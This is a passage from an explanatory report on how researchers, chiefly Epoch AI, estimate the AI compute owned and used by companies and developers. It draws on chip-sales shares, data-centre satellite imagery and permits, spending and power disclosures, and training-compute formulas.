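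Epoch AI had no new analyst estimates for 2025, so it checked Meta's old share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue against Meta's capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and computers. Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year was roughly $200 billion. A share of 11% would mean that Meta spent $22 billion on Nvidia's products, or 31% of its $72 billion in capital spending. A share of 13% would mean $26 billion, or 36%.

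Epoch AI raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%. If the share had stayed at 11%, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI thought this unlikely because AI was presumably behind the rapid growth in Meta's spending.

The evidence for this change is suggestive at best. Meta also buys AMD's chips and has had Broadcom make custom ones, so Nvidia's share of its spending could really have fallen. When Epoch AI calculated more directly what share of Meta's capital spending went to Nvidia, it again got about 11%. The two percentage points in dispute amount to roughly 130,000 H100e for the first three quarters of 2025 alone.

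The check works less well for Google and Amazon. Google's capital spending of around $90 billion in 2025 also paid for data centres full of TPUs, and a large minority of Amazon's goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. For these two, Epoch AI relies more on press reports of large orders, and on the requirement that all the shares add up to what Nvidia told investors. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Epoch AI scaled all five shares down so that they totalled 53%.

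A share of revenue still isn't quite a share of chips, because the largest customers pay less for each one. If they account for a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, then each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by this factor:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50% and a discount of 5% to 10%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06, so Meta's 13% share of revenue corresponds to 13.3% to 13.7% of the chips. Epoch AI also assumes that the big American buyers got the same mix of chips as everyone else outside China.

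Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, because of its TPUs, and that the five hyperscalers together held about 71% of the world total. Epoch AI also points out that the order of two companies can be fairly certain even when the uncertainty ranges for their holdings overlap. Both ranges include the uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales, and if Nvidia sold more chips than expected, both companies probably have more.

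### Who is in "Other"

Epoch AI assigns about 60% of all Nvidia compute to the five hyperscalers and at least 3% to xAI. After it also subtracts CoreWeave's share and official sales to China, roughly a quarter remains, which it labels "Other" because nobody has published a full breakdown.

Much of this probably belongs to the dozens of smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds. Nvidia reports that "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects that build up the AI capacity of countries outside the United States, brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. This share can't simply be subtracted from Other, because private companies own many of the projects and the same chips may belong to a neocloud in France or Canada. Other also includes Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025, and probably the buyers of chips that were smuggled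 into China.

A company's chips can be counted separately only if it discloses enough, as CoreWeave does. CoreWeave reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It had added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. In 2025 it reported only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave installed new chips in roughly the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, and estimated its fleet at about 497,000 GPUs, equivalent to 781,000 H100s.

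CoreWeave's revenue is consistent with that figure. At typical rental prices and with 80% of the fleet rented out, the estimated chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and the company's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. CoreWeave had probably also bought around 79,000 GPUs that did not yet have power at the end of the year. Counting those, it owned about 852,000 H100e.

### From buildings to chips

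To count chips by data centre, researchers first have to find the buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes searching company announcements, local news, social media and satellite images. In one case the researchers had read only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found a large site, and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

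Cooling and power equipment helps distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories in satellite images. AI data centres give off so much heat that they usually have rows of large fans on the roof or along the walls. They also have rows of diesel generators for power cuts and an electrical substation nearby. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To count the fans, researchers buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

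Local permits fill in some of what the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application lists how many generators the owner plans to install and how powerful they are. Most owners install enough to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity can be used to estimate the site's. This is less often true at the largest AI data centres, where the estimate can be too low. Owners may also change their plans after they apply.

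Company statements can be more exact. Crusoe, which is building the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI, published the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in its 2024 impact report.

When nobody has published the power capacity, Epoch AI estimates it from the cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how a cooling unit's capacity depends on its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans. Part of a building's cooling capacity is overhead, because power supplies and lights give off heat too. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit converts to about 212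 megawatts.

Estimates based on cooling equipment can be far off if the researchers mistake its type. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside even though one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

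The last step is to turn power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

Nvidia's B200 is a 1,200-watt chip, but overhead multiplies that by about 1.74, so each one needs nearly 2,100 watts of IT power. A hall with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 48,000 B200s, or 120,000 H100e. The same hall filled with H100s would have only 68,000 H100e. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so unless the company has disclosed this, Epoch AI checks the database of chip owners for what the owner was buying about a quarter before the hall opened.

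Epoch AI judges that four out of five of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It is more confident when several kinds of evidence agree. For Abilene, it had six estimates of each building's total power, based on the substation, the cooling, the gas turbines and other sources. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

### How much of the stock these counts find

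In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), Pilz and colleagues used public sources to list 500 AI supercomputers, which they estimated held 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its data-centre database covered 46% of the AI compute in operation on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Pilz and colleagues listed individual supercomputers, including many old ones, while Epoch AI lists whole sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Better searching probably explains part of the higher coverage. But the industry has also built so much since 2024, so much of it in very large sites, that a list of new giant data centres now captures more of the total than a similar list would have a few years ago.

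Most of the database's entries are in the United States, where Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is located. The database includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, to give a more balanced picture of the world. Data centres under 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and together they could hold a great deal of compute. Because the sites left out differ from those included, you can't estimate a company's or a country's total by dividing the compute at its listed sites by 46%.

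Buildings are still the best evidence for some questions. Sales figures can show how many chips Huawei made, but not how large its biggest clusters are. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that researchers examined Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and estimated that it had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

### What official energy data add

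Governments also collect figures on data centres, mainly because of the electricity they use. Since 2024 the European Union has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report information including their energy and water use to a European database. The rule covers small sites that satellite searches would miss. But the EU publishes totals for each country rather than figures for each site, and operators don't have to report which chips they have.

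In the United States, the Energy Information Administration surveys commercial buildings of all kinds every several years. The survey includes few data centres, and the gap between rounds is long for an industry whose capacity more than doubles in a year.

Neither source separates AI from other computing, because an electricity meter measures the total used by everything connected to it. The same building may run AI chips, web servers and a bank's records, and a company that rents out space may not know what its tenants have installed. Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of about 20 gigawatts. They estimated AI's share from data on shipments of servers with AI chips, which is much the same evidence used to count chips from sales.

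Official totals of data centre electricity use can still serve as a ceiling. An estimate of a country's AI compute must be wrong if it implies more electricity than all the country's data centres used.

### Checking one count against the other

A company's disclosure can correct an estimate based on its data centres, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In January 2026 Epoch AI had no sales figure for the chip, so it started from two data centres that Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, and estimated that they held about a million Trainium2s. It scaled this up to allow for Anthropic's chips elsewhere and Amazon's other customers, and published a total of 2.5 million. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, and in March Epoch AI adopted that figure.

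The count at the two sites may have been roughly right. If so, the sites held almost three quarters of all Trainium2s, rather than the two fifths that the first estimate implied, and the larger mistake was in the assumptions about chips elsewhere. But Epoch AI's range for the Indiana site alone was 500,000 to a million chips, so it may also have overestimated the number at the two sites.

The two counts are consistent for Oracle. Its estimated share of Nvidia's sales implies that it bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from the buildings that about 250,000 H100e were in place at Abilene, Oracle's largest project, by September. It is plausible that half of Oracle's purchases went there, since it also has other AI customers. If the estimate for Abilene had been 700,000, at least one of the two estimates would have been wrong.

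The same sort of comparison can expose errors in press reports. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene. That is $100,000 per chip, but such chips typically cost less than $50,000 each, including their share of the server and networking. The $40 billion probably included other equipment or a later expansion.

Chip sales generally limit how much compute the buildings can hold, so researchers can use sales counts to check whether they have overestimated a site's power or assumed chips that its owner never bought. By examining the buildings, they can learn that chips are still in a warehouse, belong to a different owner, or came from a supplier missing from the sales count, as MediaTek's TPUs could.

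The two counts share some evidence, though, so comparing them can't reveal errors in that evidence. Epoch AI estimates xAI's holdings from its data centres rather than from Nvidia's sales, so comparing those holdings with the data centres isn't an independent check. For most sites, the assumed chip type comes from the database of chip owners. The coverage figure of 46% uses the sales database for the world total, so if Epoch AI has underestimated sales, it has overestimated its coverage. If it has the wrong mix of TPUs, as it believes it did before January 2026, its figures for Google's purchases and Google's data centres will be wrong in the same direction and may still agree. Finding such errors requires outside information, such as Amazon's count of its Trainium2s or Huang's figure of 3 million Blackwells.

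## Estimating how much compute an AI developer has at its disposal

OpenAI may have had more compute available than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, even though Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents and OpenAI owned almost none. OpenAI rents its chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while DeepMind has to share Google's chips with cloud customers and Google's other products.

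Anthropic also rents its compute. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Meta Superintelligence Labs, like DeepMind, shares its parent company's chips with other parts of the business, which in Meta's case are the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

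For a tenant, researchers can start from the electricity its chips draw or from its bills. For a laboratory inside a larger company, they start from the parent's chips and estimate the laboratory's share. Epoch AI, which first published its estimates in September 2026, gives these figures for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Starting point | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
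| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own power figure | What the figure includes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips | DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power | The rival's accuracy |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips | The laboratory's share |
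| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | Company statements about its data centres | How much of the newest site was running |

### OpenAI's compute from its electricity

OpenAI has disclosed that its compute was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. It didn't say whether these figures were for IT power or the power of whole sites, which can differ a lot. A campus in Louisiana where Anthropic will run TPUs draws 330 megawatts to supply 245 megawatts of usable compute, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covered whole sites, the same ratio would leave about 1.4 gigawatts for the computers.

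Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, because technology companies usually quote IT power and the other reading leads to just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considered surprisingly low. The model also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way and for mistakes in OpenAI's total. Its median estimate of the true IT power is 1,950 megawatts.

The next step is to work out which chips used that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled what Nvidia had sold shortly before. It assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and deployment. The lag affects the estimate because Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024. A shorter lag means that more of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were Blackwells rather than Hoppers, which do less computation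 per watt.

The resulting fleet has about 1.48 Hoppers for each Blackwell. Including its share of the server and other IT equipment, a Hopper draws 1,453 watts and counts as 1 H100e. A GB200, the main Blackwell version, draws 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53. The mix therefore provides:

(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 W + 2,090 W) = about 945 H100e per megawatt

At that rate, 1,950 megawatts would run 1.84 million H100e. The full model also includes some A100s, which are older and much less efficient Nvidia chips, and its median is 1.74 million. The result depends heavily on the mix of chips. The same power would run 1.34 million H100e if every chip were a Hopper and 2.36 million if every chip were a GB200.

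### OpenAI's compute from its bills

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A year's total isn't the rate at the end of the year, which is higher if spending is growing. When spending grows steadily by a factor *g* each year:

year-end rate = annual total × ln *g* ÷ (1 − 1/*g*)

OpenAI's spending grew 2.4-fold, so the year-end rate was about 1.5 times the 2025 total, or $24 billion a year. The number of chips follows from the rental price:

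H100e = year-end rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI estimated 1.64 million H100e from the rental prices of the time, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Assuming steady growth, that estimate corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

The two methods' estimates differ much more for the end of 2024. The power method gives 384,000 H100e (276,000 to 485,000) and the spending method gives 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000). If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, it was about $10 billion a year at that point, enough to rent 506,000 H100e at $2.30 an hour or 384,000 at about $3. One-year H100 rentals cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to just over $2 during 2024. The lower count would therefore make sense if OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices on older contracts, or if most of the growth in spending came later in 2025 and spending was still below $10 billion a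 year at the end of 2024.

OpenAI's compute grew an estimated 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at each year-end, while the spending method requires guessing both a growth curve and a price.

Other evidence is too vague to settle the matter. Nvidia's annual report mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that bought a meaningful amount of cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This is almost certainly OpenAI, but Nvidia gave no amount. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion, close to half of them paid to Microsoft. That makes $16.3 billion for compute plausible, but some of the money paid to Microsoft may have been for other things, and OpenAI had other suppliers.

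### How far the two methods are independent

The two results for 2025 differ by only 6%, which is less than the margin of error of either method. The intervals are wide enough that a gap like the one for 2024 would not be surprising, so part of the agreement for 2025 is probably luck.

Both methods also rely on OpenAI's definition of which compute is its own, and both probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. If those chips should be counted, both estimates are too low, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

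The choice between IT power and site power wasn't fully independent either. Epoch AI favoured IT power partly because site power gave a number that seemed too low. If OpenAI's spending was one reason it seemed too low, the spending method had already influenced the power method before anyone compared them.

The chip mix is less of a concern. In a SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025, an H100 cost $1.30 an hour and a GB200 $3.30, which is also about $1.30 per H100e, so a wrong chip mix would hardly affect the spending method. It would distort the power method, so the agreement between the two methods is evidence that Epoch AI has the mix roughly right.

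### Anthropic, where the evidence conflicts

Anthropic has not disclosed its capacity at the end of 2025. The main evidence is a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic's data centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked to investors, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Converting this power into chips is harder than for OpenAI because Anthropic uses Trainium chips and TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips used 52% of the power and provided about 754 H100e per megawatt, and it assumes 977 for the other chips. The combined average is 865 H100e per megawatt, so 1,377 megawatts (the median of the power range) gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

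The spending reports imply a smaller fleet. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent. Epoch AI suggests possible explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, its custom chips may be cheaper to rent or use more power for the same computing speed, or the two figures may use different accounting.

Anthropic's prospectus, whose contents became public after Epoch AI built its model, can be used to test some of these. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, which raises the ratio to 45%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, so Anthropic spent $5 billion in the second half, more than twice as much. It spent about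 $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic was therefore spending roughly $12 billion a year at the end of 2025, about half of OpenAI's $24 billion.

The power ratio also needs adjusting, because Trainium2 provides less computing speed per watt than Blackwell. Measured in H100e, Anthropic's estimated fleet was 68% of OpenAI's rather than three quarters. A spending ratio of 50% is consistent with a compute ratio of 68% if Anthropic paid about 27% less than OpenAI per H100e-hour.

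A discount of that size is plausible. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, although Google and Amazon may not pass all their savings on to tenants. If Anthropic paid the same price as OpenAI, it would have had about 870,000 H100e, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The filing therefore greatly reduces the conflict but gives some reason to think the true figure is below 1.19 million.

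Counting chips at Anthropic's data centres doesn't show which of these figures is right, because the company also rented an unknown number of TPUs and Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. A site in Mississippi had another 200,000 H100e, and Anthropic was probably its main user. If Anthropic had 870,000 H100e in total, the rented TPUs and Nvidia chips would account for at least 200,000 of them, or at least 520,000 if the total was 1.19 million.

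### Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips

For DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplies three numbers:

4.98 million H100e owned by Google × 0.69 operational × 0.46 for DeepMind = 1.58 million H100e

The first number has the best evidence. It adds about 3.73 million H100e of TPUs to 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips. Both figures come from the sales estimates described earlier, so any mistake about the TPU mix affects this number too. The second number is based on an assumed deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters. There is little evidence on these lags, but Google was buying so fast that a short delay left almost a third of its chips not yet running.

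The third number contains most of the guesswork. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. But Google Cloud also serves DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses, so DeepMind uses part of both halves:

DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% of the Cloud half + 0.5 × 57% of the internal half = 46%

Only the 0.5 comes from Google, which didn't say whether this was a share of electricity, money or computing speed. For the 35%, Epoch AI reasons that Google sold less AI to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic did, so serving Gemini to businesses should have taken less than 1 million of the 1.6 to 2 million H100e in the Cloud half. This uses Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, so an error in those would also affect DeepMind's figure.

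The 57% figure has the weakest support. In 2025, Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on a category that is mostly shared AI research, which is not far below the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Google's own chips also cost it much less per hour than OpenAI pays to rent chips. If half of Alphabet's $16.8 billion went on compute, DeepMind could have had around 1 million H100e for research alone, though Epoch AI thinks that may be too high. The category also includes legal costs and philanthropy, and nobody outside the company knows how much went on staff.

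SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at about 40% of all Google's compute, which is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's statement. If Cloud takes 50% and DeepMind's training 40%, only 10% is left for Google's consumer chatbot, AI answers in search, advertising and everything else. At least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something different.

Google published no split for 2024, so Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind had between 25% and 75% of the total, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". The resulting estimate was 420,000 H100e, with an interval of 214,000 to 775,000.

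### From uncertain inputs to an interval

Epoch AI calculates its intervals by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. One draw for DeepMind might be 5.2 million H100e owned, 80% of them operational and a 55% share of those, which gives 2.29 million H100e. Another might be 4.6 million, 60% and 38%, which gives 1.05 million. After many draws, Epoch AI (2026) sorts the results, takes the middle one as its estimate and reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

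This range is narrower than the one obtained by combining all the lowest inputs and all the highest ones. For DeepMind, that would give 0.75 to 3.45 million, but three independent inputs rarely all come out low or all come out high together. The interval for Google's owned chips extends a factor of about 1.17 above and below the middle. For the operational share the factor is 1.26, and for DeepMind's share it is 1.45. When independent inputs of this kind are multiplied, the factor *f* for the result is approximately:

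(ln *f*)² = (ln 1.17)² + (ln 1.26)² + (ln 1.45)²

This gives a factor of 1.6, which matches the published interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. By the same formula, the factor would fall to 1.32 if Google published DeepMind's exact share, but only to 1.55 if it published an exact count of its chips.

The interval is wider when errors in the inputs tend to go in the same direction. Epoch AI accounts for this in DeepMind's shares of the two halves, since someone who underestimates DeepMind's importance within Google would probably set both shares too low. It treats errors in Google's Nvidia and TPU counts as independent, which it acknowledges is a simplification.

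An interval is only as reliable as the input ranges people chose, and the ranges for DeepMind's share are largely judgement. The simulation turns that judgement into a precise-looking number without adding evidence. The intervals are still useful for comparing developers. If the errors are independent, the intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind imply odds of only about three to two that OpenAI had more compute.

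### Meta and SpaceXAI

Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, that 74% of this was operational, and that its laboratory had 52% of the operational compute. That makes about 890,000 H100e, and chips rented from cloud companies bring the median estimate to just under 1 million.

The 52% comes mainly from analysts' opinions. Some said in passing on a podcast that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute added in 2025 to the laboratory. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", but this doesn't set a useful limit on recommendation systems' share of the AI spending. Suppose AI took 70% of the capital spending and the core business took 51%. The core business would include the 30% not spent on AI, leaving 21% for recommendation systems, which is only 30% of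 the AI spending.

Meta also signed several large cloud contracts in 2025, including one with CoreWeave, and the suppliers' accounts help show that little of this capacity had arrived by the end of the year. In early 2026, only two customers each accounted for more than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's eventual rate. Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was running at the end of 2025.

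SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because the same company owned and used its main data centres until May 2026. Company statements support a total of 554,000 H100e at Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2. The main uncertainty is whether some of the next 110,000 chips were running by the end of December. Epoch AI published a median of 615,000 in September, and its model now gives 635,000.

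### Which compute belongs to a developer

When a cloud company runs a developer's models for its own customers, analysts can count the chips toward either company's compute. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models this way, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's.

Epoch AI uses each developer's accounting to decide which chips to count. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes the chips in its estimate for Anthropic. It leaves Microsoft's chips out of its estimate for OpenAI, because OpenAI didn't pay for them and booked only 20% of the revenue. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue, which weakens the case for counting those chips.

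Cloud partners use enough compute to run developers' models that it affects comparisons. Microsoft's chips for running OpenAI's models may have equalled up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic on the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid cloud partners as their share of revenue in 2025. The partners probably received between 20% and 40% of each sale, so sales through them came to roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running its models. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, so running Claude for the partners' customers took only about 10% of the total.

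*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) supports a figure of that size. It reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. The cloud partners' share may be growing, though. Anthropic has said it will use some of its additional Amazon capacity for Claude in Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

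By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Excluding the cloud partners' 10% from Anthropic's total lowers this to about 62%, while adding the full 25% to OpenAI's total instead lowers it to 55%. Whether to count partners' chips depends on the purpose of the estimate. A developer usually can't move those chips to research, so they don't help it train its next model, but they belong in an estimate of how much compute is used worldwide to run its models.

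At Google and Meta, it is hard to separate "frontier" AI, meaning work on the most advanced general models, from other AI work. DeepMind may help improve the systems that select advertisements, and it isn't clear whether image and video generators count as frontier AI. Epoch AI tries to include basic research and leave out the core business, but it has no firm definition and assumes that its wide intervals cover the ambiguity. They probably do for a single year, but if Google changed how it divides work between its teams, DeepMind's compute could appear to grow even if Google had installed no new chips.

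### What the 2026 disclosures add

Anthropic's prospectus has made its compute spending much easier to follow. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). At that rate, it would spend about $39 billion a year.

OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If its spending grew steadily towards that total, its rate in the third quarter would have been about $55 billion a year. Anthropic's rate would then have been roughly 70% of OpenAI's, up from about half at the end of 2025. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) gives growth rates that fit this rise, with Anthropic's spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

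Estimating how many chips Anthropic uses from its compute spending has become harder because prices now vary so much. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If they are Blackwells, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, while Anthropic's 2025 figures imply about $1.15. A budget of $39 billion a year would rent 3.9 million H100e at the lower price and 1 million at the higher one.

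Known additions help narrow this down. By the summer, Anthropic had rented the 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1, and the Indiana campus had grown by about 200,000 H100e. Added to Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, these make nearly 1.7 million H100e, so Anthropic was probably paying less than $2.70 an hour on average. Parekh cites a projection by Measured AI, a construction newsletter, that Anthropic's capacity will reach 5 gigawatts this year. Even at 2025 efficiency, that would be 4.3 million H100e. To reach that, Anthropic would need either very low prices or a steep rise in spending in the last quarter.

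The Colossus agreement also means that SpaceX's chip count no longer shows how much compute SpaceXAI can use. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026 and that SpaceXAI could use around 1.1 million of them, before the Google contract reduced that by another 280,000. The split could change again quickly, because either side can end the Anthropic agreement with 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted in Willison (2026).

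Most of the large figures in the news describe compute that developers don't yet have. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports an agreement for up to 5 gigawatts, with more than $100 billion of spending over a decade. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* cites a tally by The Information, which found that Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts in 11 months, about ten times what it was using at the end of 2025. By June 2026 Anthropic had also signed $321 billion of leases that had not started. Global Data Center Hub warns that the totals in the filing overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

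Anthropic is also starting to lease chips directly and place them in buildings that other companies run for it, which it calls Anthropic Direct. The first of these sites opened in 2026. Forlini reports that the company expects such arrangements to make up a growing share of its compute investment. As that share grows, fewer of its chips will appear in a cloud company's fleet, and its payments for chips, buildings and electricity may appear in different parts of its accounts. Analysts who use the spending method will then have to add up costs that a single cloud bill used to cover.

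## How developers divide compute among training, experiments and customers

Two companies with equally large fleets of AI chips can use them very differently, one mostly to train new models and the other mostly to serve customers. Outsiders can estimate the compute for a single training run more accurately than for any other use, provided the developer has published a few facts about the model.

### Two estimates of one training run

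One method starts from the model and the text it learned from:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per token for each of its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. For each token, the model first predicts what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four.

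The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation, as in the earlier formula for work done.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024, for anyone to try both. Its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

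Meta also reported that training took 30.84 million H100-hours, or about 80 days on 16,000 chips, with utilisation between 38% and 43%. At 40%, and with the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the hardware method gives:

(30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second result is 16% higher, probably in part because of lost time. Meta counted 466 interruptions in a 54-day period, and chips waiting for a restart add to the hours without doing any training. But Meta kept the lost time below 10%, so something else must have contributed. The hours may include later stages of training that are not counted in the 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula also ignores the computation needed to compare each token with earlier ones, which adds a few per cent at ordinary text lengths.

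### Why the formulas fail for newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the number of parameters or training tokens for their leading models. Outsiders can still estimate training compute from the hardware, but they have to guess most of the inputs. If a developer has a cluster of 50,000 H100s, an analyst might assume that it trained a model on the whole cluster for two to four months at 40% utilisation, which comes to 1–2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the developer may have used only part of the cluster or stopped sooner. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says outsiders' guesses about the company have generally been too high.

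Many newer models are also sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct calculation uses the smaller parameter count, and the formula then gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total count gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so someone who knew only the total size of a sparse model could overestimate its training compute 18-fold.

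Epoch AI estimates that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Developers now follow pre-training with long periods of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

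Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer uses every attempt, generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP. It can still take up most of the chips' time, because the model has to produce its tokens one after another while the chips wait for data from memory. Suppose utilisation is 5% during generation and 35% during learning:

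generation: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of chip time

learning: 6 ÷ 0.35 = 17 units of chip time

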